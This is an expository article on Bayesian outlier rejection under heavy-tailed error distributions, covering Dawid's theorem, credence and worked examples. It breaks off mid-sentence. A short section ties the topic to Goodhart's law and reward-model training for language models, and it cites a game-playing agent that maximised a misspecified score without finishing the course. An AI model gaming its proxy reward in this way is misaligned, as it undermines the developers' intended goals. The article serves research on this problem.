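# Bayesian Outlier Rejection and Goodhart's Law with Heavy-Tailed Errors

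## Background: a large reading has two possible explanations

In Bayesian statistics, outlier rejection occurs when an observation lies so far from everything else known about a quantity that it has almost no influence on the conclusion. This follows from probability theory, without a separate rule for discarding bad data, when the analyst assumes that very large errors are more common than very large true values. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it as a target. Statisticians have worked on outlier rejection since 1961, and AI safety researchers began proving closely related theorems about Goodhart's law in 2023. Both lines of work start from the same simple model, in which someone sees the sum of a true value and an error but neither part separately.

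### The model

Let V be the true value, X the error, and U = V + X the reading. For example, V might be the real effect of a drug, U the effect a trial reports, and X the error from chance and bad record-keeping. V and X are random and independent, so knowing the true value does not help predict the size or direction of the error. Independence is a strong assumption that often fails in applications, but it keeps the mathematics simple enough to see how the shapes of the two distributions affect the result.

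If the reading U is very large, then the true value V is large, the error X is large, or both are somewhat large. We can't tell which from the reading alone, because every split of U into V and X fits it equally well. Which explanation is more likely depends on how rare large true values are compared with large errors.

Bayes' theorem turns that comparison into a calculation. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is known about V before the reading arrives; call its density g. The error has density f. If the true value were v, the error would have to be u − v to produce the reading u, so f(u − v) measures how well the candidate v accounts for what the analyst saw. This is the likelihood. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the distribution of V in the light of the reading:

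posterior density at v ∝ g(v) × f(u − v)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the omitted constant makes the total probability equal one. A candidate value has a high posterior probability if it was plausible before the reading and the error required to explain the reading is also plausible.

In the textbook case, V and X both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reading of 10 then gives a posterior centred on 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. This is odd because a true value of 5 is five standard deviations from the prior mean and also requires an error of five standard deviations, each of which has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. The posterior is also exactly as narrow as it would have been after a reading of 0, so the stated uncertainty doesn't reflect the disagreement between the prior and the reading.

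Statisticians call this situation a conflict between two sources of information, here the prior and the reading, which point to values far apart relative to their stated precision. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, object to the normal model because it resolves a conflict by compromise, and the compromise may contradict both sources. Distributions with heavier tails usually lead to a posterior that follows one source and wholly or partly rejects the other.

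### Light tails and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre. The table compares how quickly the probability of exceeding x falls as x grows for three distributions: a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an exponential with mean 1, and a power law (Pareto) distribution for which this probability is 1/x² when x is above 1.

| Probability of exceeding | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
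|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 148 | 1 in 25 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 1 in 10⁸⁸ | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 400 |

At x = 2, the three probabilities are within about a factor of ten of one another. At x = 20, the power law still produces a value that large once in 400 draws, while we would not expect the normal to produce one in the lifetime of the universe. Widening the normal curve only moves the gap to larger values. With a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the normal probability falls to 1 in 10²³ at x = 100, where the power law probability is still 1 in 10,000.

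If a draw has already passed 10, the chance that it passes 11 is about 1 in 40,000 under the normal, 37% under the exponential and 83% under the power law. Under a power law, a draw that passes a high threshold can easily be well above it.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than that of any exponential distribution, whose tail falls by the same factor with every additional unit. In symbols, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Nair, Wierman and Zwart acknowledge in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that this boundary looks arbitrary at first, but they defend it because distributions on either side behave differently and require different mathematical tools. Normal distributions, and all distributions with a fixed upper limit, are light-tailed. Heavy-tailed distributions include the Pareto, the lognormal (the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm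 is normal) and the Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails. Some heavy-tailed distributions have infinite variance, and a few have no mean.

### One large part or several moderate ones

Light and heavy tails lead to different explanations of a large total. Nair and colleagues imagine a class of about fifty students whose total height and total number of Twitter followers are both surprisingly large. Heights are light-tailed, so the natural explanation is that many students are a little taller than average, perhaps because the basketball team is taking the course, rather than that one student is extremely tall. The natural explanation for the follower total, which is heavy-tailed, is that one student is a celebrity and the rest are ordinary.

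Suppose two independent parts add up to 10, and compare an even split, 5 and 5, with a lopsided one, 10 and 0. The probability density of each split is the product of the densities of its parts. If both parts are standard normal, the even split is about 70 billion times more likely, because one deviation of 10 is far rarer than two deviations of 5 together. If both are exponential, every split is equally likely. Draws from the power law in the table cannot go below 1, so the lopsided split becomes 9 and 1, which is about 21 times more likely than 5 and 5. This advantage grows with the total. At a sum of 100, a split of 99 and 1 is about 16,000 times more likely than 50 and 50.

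In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman shows the same change within a single family, the Weibull distributions, which are heavy-tailed or light-tailed depending on one parameter. When two draws from a Weibull distribution with mean 1 add up to 10, each probably contributed about 5 if the distribution is light-tailed. If it is heavy-tailed, one draw probably contributed almost all of the 10.

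These two patterns are called the conspiracy principle and the catastrophe principle. Both describe several independent, non-negative draws from one distribution, given that their sum exceeds a high threshold t. As t grows, the probability that the largest draw alone exceeds t tends to 1 under the catastrophe principle and to 0 under the conspiracy principle. Almost all the heavy-tailed distributions in common use satisfy the catastrophe principle, but a few contrived ones do not. Mathematicians therefore work with a slightly narrower class, the subexponential distributions. For these, as x grows, the probability that the sum of two draws exceeds x approaches twice the probability that a single draw does, because either draw may be the large one.

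Earthquake deaths fit the pattern well. According to Nair and colleagues, earthquakes killed about 320,600 people worldwide in 2010, an estimated 316,000 of them in a single earthquake in Haiti. In 2011 earthquakes killed about 22,000 people, nearly 21,000 of them in the Tōhoku earthquake in Japan.

The principle is harder to apply to an event whose parts nobody can observe. The economist Scott Sumner has argued that extreme events generally have multiple causes, citing Bob Beamon's record long jump of 1968 as one example. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) replies that they usually have a single cause. Beamon's jump of 8.9 metres lies well outside the normal curve that a sum of many small influences would produce, which points to one big influence. A heavy-tailed total must have at least one heavy-tailed part, which supports this reasoning. But a single jump is weak evidence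 about the shape of a tail, and the principle does not identify the cause.

### When the two tails differ

In the class of students, all the parts came from the same distribution, but the true value and the error in a reading usually come from different ones. When one of the two has a heavier tail, it accounts for nearly all of an extreme reading.

In this example, V is still normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but X has a Cauchy distribution, the Student t with one degree of freedom, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²). The next table shows the expected true value after various readings, both for this error and for a normal one.

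| Reading u | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

With a normal error, each extra unit in the reading adds half a unit to the estimate, however large the reading is. With a Cauchy error, the estimate rises, levels off for readings between 2 and 3, and then declines towards the prior mean of 0, so a reading of 10 is weaker evidence of a high true value than a reading of 1. An analyst who sees a 10 concludes that the measurement went wrong and relies on the prior instead.

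Swapping the two distributions reverses the conclusion. If true values follow the Cauchy distribution and errors follow the normal, a reading of 10 gives an expected true value of 9.8. A large true value is now the more likely explanation, so the analyst believes the reading and discards the prior. If both tails are heavy and of similar weight, the posterior can have two separate peaks, one near the prior's centre and one near the reading, with little probability in between.

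Cunningham gives everyday examples of the rise and fall. A low price is attractive until it becomes suspiciously low. If a company tests a change to its website and measures an improvement of 2%, give or take 1%, the evidence is persuasive. If it measures 50%, give or take 1%, it probably set up the experiment wrongly. An analyst can easily misjudge the tail of X here, because the "give or take 1%" describes only sampling noise, which is close to normal in a large experiment. The full error also includes errors from the occasional broken experiment, which make the tail heavy.

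In another of Cunningham's examples, the larger reading is instead the more credible one. A 5% higher rate of birth defects associated with a drug is probably due to differences between the people who take it and those who do not, but a 500% higher rate is probably due to the drug itself. The model predicts this if true effects have a heavier tail than errors do, which would be the case if such differences between patients can produce modest associations but hardly ever enormous ones.

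A statistician who chooses the tails of a model therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, which source of information will lose its influence when sources conflict. Some do this deliberately. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, describe using heavy-tailed distributions to resolve conflicts in favour of the source the modeller finds more credible. The choice is hard to check against data because extreme readings are rare, so a sample contains little information about the tails.

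### Two questions about the same model

A statistician is given a reading U = u and wants to know what to believe about V. The answer is the posterior distribution of V, often summarised by its mean, E[V | U = u], which is the quantity in the table above.

An optimiser instead chooses among many possible outcomes, each with an unobservable true value V and an observable score U, usually called a proxy. The optimiser wants to know how much true value to expect from outcomes with high scores. If they accept any outcome that scores at least t, the answer is E[V | U ≥ t], and optimising harder means raising t.

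Goodhart's law is a warning about this second activity. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it in 1997 as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites an AI agent that learned to play a racing video game by maximising a badly specified score. The agent achieved a high score but never finished the course.

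Kwa and colleagues are mainly concerned with training language models, where the proxy is often a reward model, a learned function that scores a system's outputs and stands in for human judgement. Developers fit the reward model to people's ratings, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. The ratings are limited in number and the people who give them have biases, so the score always contains some error. Here V is the real quality of an output, U is the reward model's score, and X is the difference between them. Three of their six theorems require this error to be independent of quality, and they acknowledge that in practice it does not seem to be.

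Bruno de Finetti described the Bayesian rejection of outliers in 1961, Philip Dawid gave general conditions for it in 1973, and Anthony O'Hagan extended the theory to samples of several observations in 1979. O'Hagan and Pericchi reviewed fifty years of such results in 2012. Kwa and Thomas published their first theorems in 2023, showing that selecting on a proxy with a sufficiently heavy-tailed error yields no true value in the limit. The 2024 paper extended the analysis to the training of language models.

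## Six measurements, one of them far from the rest

O'Hagan and Pericchi illustrate conflict between readings with six measurements of the same quantity: 1.5, 2.6, 0.3, 0.9, 2.2 and 25.5. Five lie within 2.3 units of one another, and the sixth is almost 23 units above the next highest. Each reading is the true value V plus an independent error. The analyst knows nothing about V beforehand, so uses a flat prior, which gives every value of V the same density. The posterior density at v is then proportional to f(u₁ − v) × … × f(u₆ − v), where f is the error density and u₁, …, u₆ are the readings.

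If the errors are normal with variance 1, the posterior centres on the average of the six readings, 5.5, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 6.3. None of the readings falls inside that interval. The first five alone would give an interval from 0.6 to 2.4, and the sixth alone would give one from 23.5 to 27.5. If V really were 5.5, the sixth error would be 20 standard deviations, and the other five would each be at least 2.9 standard deviations in the opposite direction. As in the earlier example with normal distributions, the interval is no wider than it would be if the readings agreed.

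To delete the 25.5 and report 1.5, the average of the rest, the analyst needs a rule for deleting readings. If the sixth reading were 5 instead, it would be much harder to decide whether to delete it. The physicist Sivia argues in *Dealing with Duff Data* that the classical problem of outliers does not really exist for a Bayesian, because finding an outlier shows that the model of the data was inadequate. On this view, the analyst should keep all six readings and change the assumption about the errors.

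### Readings of unknown precision

In 1961 de Finetti questioned the assumption that the analyst knows how precise each reading is. Suppose that each reading has its own variance, which the analyst doesn't know. If the analyst knew the variances, the best estimate of V would be an average of the readings weighted by their precision, which is one divided by the variance. Since the analyst doesn't, they have to be inferred from the readings, together with V. An error of 24 is practically impossible if the variance is 1 but unremarkable if the variance is 600. An analyst who sees 25.5 alongside five readings near 1.5 therefore concludes that the sixth reading is probably very imprecise and gives it little weight, without having to decide in advance which reading is bad.

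Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, credit Dennis Lindley with the practical recommendation that followed in 1968, to replace normal distributions with heavy-tailed ones. The two ideas are closely connected, because a normal error with an unknown variance has a heavier tail than one with a known variance. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a scale mixture of normals.

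The Student t distribution is the standard example. Write λ for the precision of a reading, and suppose that before seeing the data the analyst gives λ a gamma distribution (a common choice for positive quantities) with mean 1 and density proportional to λ^(ν/2 − 1) × e^(−νλ/2). For a given λ, the density of an error x is proportional to λ^(1/2) × e^(−λx²/2). Multiplying the two and integrating over all possible precisions gives the density of the error when the precision is unknown:

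f(x) ∝ ∫ λ^((ν+1)/2 − 1) × e^(−λ(ν + x²)/2) dλ ∝ (ν + x²)^(−(ν+1)/2)

This is the Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Far from the centre, its density falls as a power law, x^(−(ν+1)), even though every distribution in the mixture is normal. When ν is small, the analyst is very unsure of the precision and the tails are heavy. As ν grows, the precision becomes nearly certain to be close to 1 and the t distribution approaches the normal.

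By the same calculation, a reading with an error of x has an expected precision of (ν + 1)/(ν + x²), so larger errors get less weight. With 5 degrees of freedom, the expected precision is 1.2 for an error of 0, 0.2 for an error of 5 and about 0.01 for an error of 24. The reading of 25.5, whose error is about 24, therefore has less than a hundredth of the weight of a reading in the middle of the group.

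De Finetti's argument leads to rejection only if the variance can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the analyst believes that every reading has variance 1 if it is good and 100 if it is bad. The tail of this mixture is still normal, just wider. A far-off reading is certainly bad, but its variance cannot exceed 100, so it keeps at least a hundredth of the weight of any other reading, however far off it is. At extreme distances it keeps much more. If the sixth reading were 1,000, the most probable explanation would be that all six readings are bad, because V could then lie closer to the sixth and the largest error would be smaller. All six would have the same weight, and the estimate would be their average, about 168.

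### The estimate as the sixth reading moves out

O'Hagan and Pericchi repeat the analysis using t-distributed errors with 5 degrees of freedom and move the sixth reading step by step away from the others. The table shows their posterior means next to the means for normal errors. The last column gives the posterior variance under the t model, calculated for the same data with the scale of the t distribution set to 1.

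| Sixth reading | Mean, normal errors | Mean, t errors | Variance, t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.61 | 0.201 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 0.226 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 1.83 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 2.92 | 1.68 | 0.262 |
| 25.5 | 5.50 | 1.57 | 0.256 |
| Further and further out | no limit | 1.51 | 0.255 |

The estimate rises at first, peaks at about 1.85 when the sixth reading is between 4 and 5, and then falls back to 1.51, which is what the other five readings give on their own. (It isn't exactly 1.5, because the t model does not weight those five equally either.)

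As the reading moves farther from the others, the growing distance would raise the estimate if the reading's weight stayed the same, but the weight falls. The effect on the estimate depends on the product of distance and weight, which is 6x/(5 + x²) for an error x. This product increases until x is about 2.2. Beyond that, the weight falls faster than the distance grows, and for large errors the product is close to 6/x. With normal errors, the weight is constant, so the product is x and keeps growing.

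The sixth reading's effect declines slowly with distance. At 25.5 it still raises the estimate by 0.06, and it would have to be at about 150 before its effect fell to 0.01. Rejection means that the effect approaches zero in the limit, and at realistic distances a rejected reading usually still has a small effect. Here the effect is negligible compared with the posterior standard deviation of 0.5.

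The posterior variance also rises and then falls as the sixth reading moves away from the others. A sixth reading at 2 or 3 makes the analyst more certain than the other five alone would. But a reading at 5 makes the analyst less certain, raising the variance from 0.255 to 0.271. It could be a reasonable measurement, in which case V is probably around 2, or a mistake, in which case V is probably around 1.5, and the data aren't enough to tell which. At 25.5 there is little doubt that the reading is a mistake, and the variance is lower again. O'Hagan called this temporary growth in uncertainty a moment of indecision.

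The effect is more pronounced when a single reading conflicts with a prior. In the earlier example with a standard normal prior and a Cauchy error, a reading of 4 gives a posterior variance of 1.15, so the analyst is less certain about V than before the measurement, when the variance was 1.

Allowing for outliers makes the estimate less precise when there are none. With the sixth reading at 2, all six agree, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.45 under the t model compared with 0.41 under the normal one. Sivia's method loses more precision because it treats the error bar quoted with each reading as a lower bound on the real one. On data without outliers, the estimate barely moves, but its error bar is about twice as wide.

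### Adding up credence

The six readings have the same error distribution and the flat prior favours no value of V, so nothing in the model marks the 25.5 as suspect. The analysis rejects it because the other five readings are close together. If V is near 1.5, only one reading has an error of about 24, whereas if V is near 25.5, five do. Under the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the density of a large error of size d is roughly proportional to d^(−6), so one such error contributes a factor of d^(−6) and five contribute d^(−30).

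O'Hagan calls the exponent credence. A Student t distribution has a credence of its degrees of freedom plus one, so each reading here has a credence of 6. When independent readings agree, their densities multiply and their credences add, so the five readings near 1.5 have a total credence of 30. Andrade and O'Hagan extend the definition to light-tailed distributions such as the normal, which have infinite credence because their densities fall faster than any power.

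Credence and variance also play different roles. When the sources agree, each one's variance determines its weight. When they conflict, the outcome depends on the tails, and therefore on credence. A precise source can still have low credence, such as an instrument that is normally accurate to a tenth of a unit but occasionally fails completely.

Suppose the sources form two groups, A and B, whose centres are a distance d apart. If V is near one group, every source in the other has an error of about d. For large d, the odds in favour of A are therefore proportional to d raised to the power (credence of A − credence of B). If A has the larger total credence, these odds grow without limit as d increases, and the posterior approaches what it would be without B. If the totals are equal, the odds settle at a fixed value and the posterior keeps two separate peaks. The prior counts as another source,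 with its own credence.

For example, suppose a prior has a credence of 9, such as a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, and several Cauchy readings agree with each other but lie far from the prior. Each Cauchy reading has a credence of 2. Four readings have a total credence of 8, so in the limit the posterior rejects them and follows the prior. With a fifth, the total is 10, so the posterior follows the readings instead.

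However, the limit can be a poor guide until the distance is very large. If the prior and the errors have a scale of 1, and the four readings coincide exactly at a distance d from the prior's centre, the odds in favour of the prior are about d/4,400 for large d. At a distance of 20, the posterior still puts nearly all its probability near the four readings, even though the prior dominates in the limit. The odds are even at a distance of about 4,400, and at 44,000 they favour the prior by only ten to one. The credences differ by just 1, so the odds change in proportion to the distance, and the constant matters more than the exponent at any distance an analyst is likely to meet. With credences of 30 and 6, as in the six measurements, the odds change with the 24th power of the distance, so the limit is a good guide at much shorter distances.

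If all the sources have equally heavy tails, adding up credence amounts to counting sources. Desgagné and Angers (2007), in *Conflicting information and location parameter inference*, give the example of a portfolio manager who asks ten experts to predict the next day's return on a stock index. The manager models each prediction, and their own prior belief, with a t distribution on 10 degrees of freedom, which gives eleven sources with a credence of 11 each. The posterior can reject up to five sources that move far from the rest in the same direction, and more if the outliers are on opposite sides. With five sources in the middle, three far above and three far below, the posterior follows the middle five. The six outliers are a majority, but they form two separate groups, each smaller than the central one.

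It isn't entirely clear which paper first proved the result about groups. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in their review, attribute it to O'Hagan's 1979 paper, but they probably meant his 1990 paper. Desgagné and Angers date the concept of credence to the 1990 paper, as do Andrade and O'Hagan, and Desgagné and Angers describe the 1979 paper as dealing with outlier rejection in a sample. In *Tony O'Hagan's Research*, a summary of his own work, O'Hagan likewise names his 1988 and 1990 papers as the ones on conflicts among many heavy-tailed sources.

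### One shared variance or several separate ones

Credences add up only if the errors are independent. Ten experts who all rely on the same faulty forecast are closer to one source than to ten. Readings can also depend on one another less obviously, through a shared variance.

In de Finetti's argument each reading has its own unknown variance. An analyst might instead assume that all six readings come from one instrument and share a single unknown variance, which is the model behind the usual textbook t interval. For any value of the shared variance, all six readings have the same weight, so the estimate is their plain average, 5.5. Averaging over the possible variances therefore gives 5.5 again. The far-off reading only makes the analyst think that the instrument is poor. With the conventional vague prior for the variance, the 95% interval runs from −4.8 to 15.8. It includes the five lower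 readings, so it represents the uncertainty better than the interval from 4.7 to 6.3, but most of it is far from any of the data.

With a shared variance, the analyst can still reject readings, but only as a block. If an informative prior places V far from all six, a large shared variance explains the conflict, and all six lose weight. With separate variances, a large variance for the sixth reading doesn't affect the other five, so the analyst can reject the sixth and keep the rest. The choice between the two models should depend on whether the source of error affects every reading, as a badly calibrated instrument does, or just one, as a copying mistake does.

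A shared variance also reduces the total credence of a group. With separate variances, n readings with ν degrees of freedom each have a total credence of n(ν + 1). If they share one variance, their joint density at a distance d falls as d^(−(n + ν)), so the total is only n + ν. The total is lower because one unusually large variance can explain all n bad readings, while the separate model needs n large variances. Five Cauchy readings with separate variances have a total credence of 10 and overturn the prior, which has a credence of 9. If the five share a variance, each still follows a Cauchy distribution on its own, but their total is 6 and the prior prevails in the limit. Nine such readings would be needed to overturn it.

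## One reading against one prior: Dawid's theorem

When a single reading conflicts with a prior, there are no other readings to show which of the two is wrong, so the outcome depends only on the shapes of the prior density g and the error density f. Dawid proved in 1973 that if f becomes almost flat far from its centre, and g has sufficiently thinner tails, the posterior for V tends to the prior as the reading u grows.

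### Three posteriors for a reading of 6

The table shows what an analyst concludes from a reading of 6 under three models. Every prior and error distribution is centred at 0 with a scale of 1.

| Prior | Error | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Probability that V is between 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 3.0 | 0.71 | 84% |
| Normal | Cauchy | 0.35 | 1.03 | 6% |
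| Cauchy | Cauchy | 3.0 | 3.16 | 13% |

The first model gives the same kind of compromise as the earlier examples with normal distributions. In the second, which Dawid's theorem covers, the posterior mean and standard deviation are close to the prior's values of 0 and 1.

Two Cauchy distributions also give a posterior mean of 3, but here the mean is a poor summary because the posterior has two equal peaks, at 0.17 and 5.83, and the density at 3 is only about a third of its height at either peak. V is probably near 0 or near 6, and the analyst can't tell which. The posterior has a single peak for readings up to 2 and two peaks for readings further out. Its variance is 1 + u²/4, so the uncertainty grows with the conflict between the reading and the prior.

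### Dawid's conditions

Andrade and O'Hagan restate the theorem with three conditions. For a reading that moves off to the right, they are:

1. Flatness: for any fixed distance h, the ratio f(u − v)/f(u) gets as close to 1 as we like, for every v between −h and h, once u is large enough.
2. No large rises: beyond some point B, f is positive, and it never climbs to more than M times a value it has already taken, for some constant M.
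3. Integrability: let k(v) be the largest value that f(u − v)/f(u) takes over all readings u. Then ∫ k(v) g(v) dv is finite.

Flatness means that a very large reading fits all reasonable candidate values about equally well. For a reading of 6, the candidates v = 1 and v = 0 require errors of 5 and 6. Under a Cauchy distribution, the smaller error is 1.4 times as likely as the larger. At a reading of 100, the factor is 1.02, so the reading hardly helps the analyst choose between the two candidates. Under a normal distribution, the factor is 245 at a reading of 6 and grows with the reading, so larger readings favour larger values of V more strongly. A normal error therefore fails the flatness condition, and no prior can make the analyst reject the reading completely.

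The condition that rules out large rises in f covers candidate values v below zero, which require an error u − v larger than the reading u. For all such v, it keeps the ratio f(u − v)/f(u) at or below M once u is greater than B. The left tail of the prior can then have any shape, since only the right tail offers another explanation for a large positive reading.

Integrability requires the prior to have thinner tails than the error. For the Cauchy distribution, k(v) is less than v² + 2, and close to it when v is large. With a standard normal prior, the integral is therefore less than the average of V² + 2, which is 3. With a Cauchy prior, g(v) falls only as 1/v², so k(v) g(v) levels off at a positive constant. The integral is then infinite and the theorem doesn't apply, which fits the two peaks in the example.

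### The proof

Bayes' theorem gives the posterior density at v as g(v) f(u − v), divided by the integral of the same product over all candidate values. Dividing the top and bottom by f(u) changes nothing but makes the limit easier to see:

posterior density at v = g(v) × [f(u − v)/f(u)] ÷ ∫ g(w) × [f(u − w)/f(u)] dw

For each fixed v, flatness makes the ratio in the numerator tend to 1, so the numerator tends to g(v). If we could also replace the ratio inside the integral with 1, the integral would become ∫ g(w) dw = 1, and the posterior density would tend to g(v).

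Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, names the integral as the main obstacle throughout this line of research. It is difficult because the ratio tends to 1 for each fixed candidate, but not for all candidates at once. At w = u the ratio is f(0)/f(u), which for a Cauchy error is 37 at a reading of 6 and about 10,000 at a reading of 100. This spike moves outwards with the reading, so it eventually passes every fixed candidate. It may still keep a share of the probability however far it moves, and with a Cauchy prior it does.

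The integrability of k(w) g(w) rules this out. By Lebesgue's dominated convergence theorem, a limit can pass inside an integral if a single function with a finite integral lies above the integrand for every value of u. Here k(w) g(w) is such a function, so the integral tends to 1, which completes the proof.

Gagnon found that earlier proofs for regression were long because they allowed very general priors. If the prior's tails fall at least exponentially fast, most of the proof follows from a simple bound on its tail probability. The same idea gives a short proof for one reading with a normal prior and a Cauchy error. It splits the integral at w = u/2. Below that point the error exceeds u/2, so the ratio is less than 4 and the limit can be taken inside the integral. Above it the ratio is at most 1 + u², but the prior probability of true values that large shrinks much faster than u² grows.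 At a reading of 10, the second part contributes at most 101 times 1 in 3.5 million, or about 0.003%.

Before the division by f(u), the integral is the probability density of the reading, since U is the sum of V and X. It behaves like f(u), so readings near u are about as common as errors near u. Almost every extreme reading comes from an extreme error, and V has its usual distribution in these cases.

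### What remains of a rejected reading

Expanding the ratio one step further shows how quickly the analyst's estimate returns to the prior mean. For a Cauchy error and a reading much larger than v,

f(u − v)/f(u) = (1 + u²)/(1 + (u − v)²) ≈ 1 + 2v/u

The posterior density is therefore close to g(v) × (1 + 2v/u), which is the prior with a slight tilt towards larger values. To find its mean, multiply by v and integrate:

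E[V | U = u] ≈ E[V] + (2/u) × E[V²]

For a standard normal prior, E[V] is 0 and E[V²] is 1, so the posterior mean behaves like 2/u. This gives 0.33 at a reading of 6, where the exact value is 0.35, and 0.02 at a reading of 100. The approximation fails for candidates near the reading, but a normal prior gives them too little probability to matter.

For Student t errors with ν degrees of freedom, the 2 becomes ν + 1, which is the credence of the error distribution. With 5 degrees of freedom, a rejected reading therefore has three times the remaining influence of a Cauchy reading at the same distance. If the prior has mean 0 and variance τ², the whole expression is multiplied by τ², because the same tilt shifts a wider prior further.

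### Precision does not prevent rejection

A more precise instrument's reading gets more weight when it agrees with the prior, but precision does little to keep the reading from being discounted when the two conflict. Suppose the prior is standard normal and the error is Cauchy with scale s, so half of all errors are smaller than s in magnitude. If the reading is 1, reducing s from 1 to 0.1 raises the estimate from 0.45 to about 0.9.

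If the reading is far out and s is small, V is either close to the reading or distributed roughly as in the prior. The odds in favour of the reading are roughly g(u)/f(u). With a scale of 0.1, the odds are even at a reading of about 3, and beyond that they shift quickly towards the prior. With a scale of 0.001, they are even at about 4.5, so making the instrument a hundred times more precise moves the point of rejection by only 1.5 units.

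This is because the scale multiplies the density of a large error by a constant, while the normal prior's density at the reading falls by ever larger factors as the reading moves away from the prior mean.

### Swapping the prior and the error

Dawid's theorem also describes the opposite outcome, in which the analyst rejects the prior. Since X = u − V, a posterior for the true value is also a posterior for the error:

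posterior density of X at x ∝ f(x) × g(u − x)

This has the same form as the posterior for V, with f and g exchanged. If g is the flat one and f has sufficiently thinner tails, the theorem implies that the posterior for X tends to f. The analyst concludes that the error was ordinary and that V lies around the reading, with density f(u − v), just as with a completely flat prior.

A Cauchy prior with a normal error therefore produces the mirror image of the earlier result. At a reading of 6, the posterior mean is 5.65 instead of 0.35, and the standard deviation is again 1.03. For a large reading u, the posterior mean is about u − 2/u. The posterior for V moves with the reading, so it has no limit as u grows, but the posterior distribution of V − u does have a limit.

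Desgagné and Angers build this symmetry into their notation by treating the centre of the prior as another observation. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the prior or the instrument was at fault. If someone models a reliable instrument with Cauchy errors and a poorly founded prior with a normal distribution, the posterior will reproduce the poor prior with high confidence.

When both tails are heavy, the lighter one usually determines the posterior's tail. Main Yaque and Navarro Veguillas (1997), in *On tail behavior in Bayesian location inference*, compared tails by their hazard rate, which is the density at a point divided by the probability of exceeding it. By this measure they found the posterior equivalent to the lightest-tailed source under rather general conditions, except when both sources are very heavy-tailed. Two Cauchy distributions illustrate the exception. Their densities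 fall as 1/v², but the posterior combining them falls as 1/v⁴, so its tail resembles neither source's.

### Easier conditions

Dawid's integrability condition is awkward to check because k(v) is a maximum over all possible readings. O'Hagan removed this difficulty in 1979 by assuming more regular errors. Their density f must be continuous and positive, rise on the far left and fall on the far right, and have a logarithm that curves upwards in the tail. Andrade and O'Hagan explain that k(v) is then at most a constant divided by f(v) when v is large, so it is enough to check that the integral of g(v)/f(v) is finite.

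The curvature matters because f(u − v) × f(v) is the density of splitting a total of u into two errors, v and u − v. If the logarithm of f curves upwards, lopsided splits are the most likely, as with the power law in the first section. At a lopsided split, one part has an ordinary size and the other is close to u, so the product is roughly a constant times f(u). The product at an even split can't exceed that, which gives the bound on k(v).

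With O'Hagan's later concept of credence, the power at which a density's tail falls, this check requires comparing only two numbers. If both densities have a credence, g(v)/f(v) falls as v to the power of g's credence minus f's, and its integral is finite if that difference is greater than 1. A Cauchy error has credence 2, so a Student t prior satisfies Dawid's condition if its credence is above 3, which means more than 2 degrees of freedom.

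Andrade and O'Hagan generalised credence in 2006 using regular variation, a mathematical theory that Jovan Karamata began in 1930. A density f is regularly varying with credence c if, for every λ > 0,

f(λx)/f(x) → λ^(−c) as x → ∞

For the Cauchy distribution, doubling a large error divides its density by about four anywhere in the tail. The definition also covers tails that are a power of x multiplied by something that changes more slowly, such as a logarithm. It applies to each tail separately, so a distribution can have different credences on the left and right. Their theorem for V makes Dawid's conditions easier to verify, but it still requires the two credences to differ by more than 1, so it doesn't extend rejection to smaller differences.

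The approach was more useful when the unknown was the spread of the errors. Suppose the analyst knows the centre but not the scale θ, and a reading y has density (1/θ) × h(y/θ), where h is a Student t density with ν degrees of freedom. Andrade and O'Hagan proved that as y grows, the posterior for θ tends to the prior multiplied by θ^ν and rescaled, provided the prior's right tail is thin enough. This is partial rejection, because the limit does not depend on y but still differs from the prior by the factor θ^ν.

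For example, if θ has an exponential prior with mean 1 and h is Cauchy, the limiting posterior density is θ × e^(−θ), which has mean 2. A single far-off reading therefore doubles the estimated spread, and moving it ten times further away adds almost nothing. Dividing a huge reading by θ changes the value of a power-law density, whereas subtracting a fixed v, as in Dawid's case, does not.

Taking logarithms turns the unknown scale into an unknown centre but doesn't restore full rejection, because the logarithm of a quantity with a power-law tail has an exponential tail, which fails the flatness condition.

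### A thinner tail is enough

Dawid's integrability condition is sufficient for rejection, but often stronger than necessary. The function k(v) is the worst ratio for each candidate v, and different candidates have their worst ratios at different readings. The integral adds up all these worst ratios, even though they don't all occur at any single reading. For any one reading, the main obstacle to rejection is the spike near v = u, which has a probability of roughly g(u)/f(u). If g(u)/f(u) tends to 0, the spike disappears even when the integral of g/f is infinite.

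Desgagné and Angers turned this observation into a theorem in 2007. For one reading and one prior, their only condition relating g to f is that g(v)/f(v) tends to 0 in the tail on the side of the conflict. They also place three conditions on f alone. The first is Dawid's flatness. The second limits f(x/2)² relative to f(x), which prevents two moderate errors from being a serious rival explanation to one large error. The third requires log f to curve upward, but f itself can be less regular if it stays within constant multiples of a density that meets this requirement.

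Any density whose right tail is proportional to the following expression satisfies all three conditions on that side if γ is less than 1:

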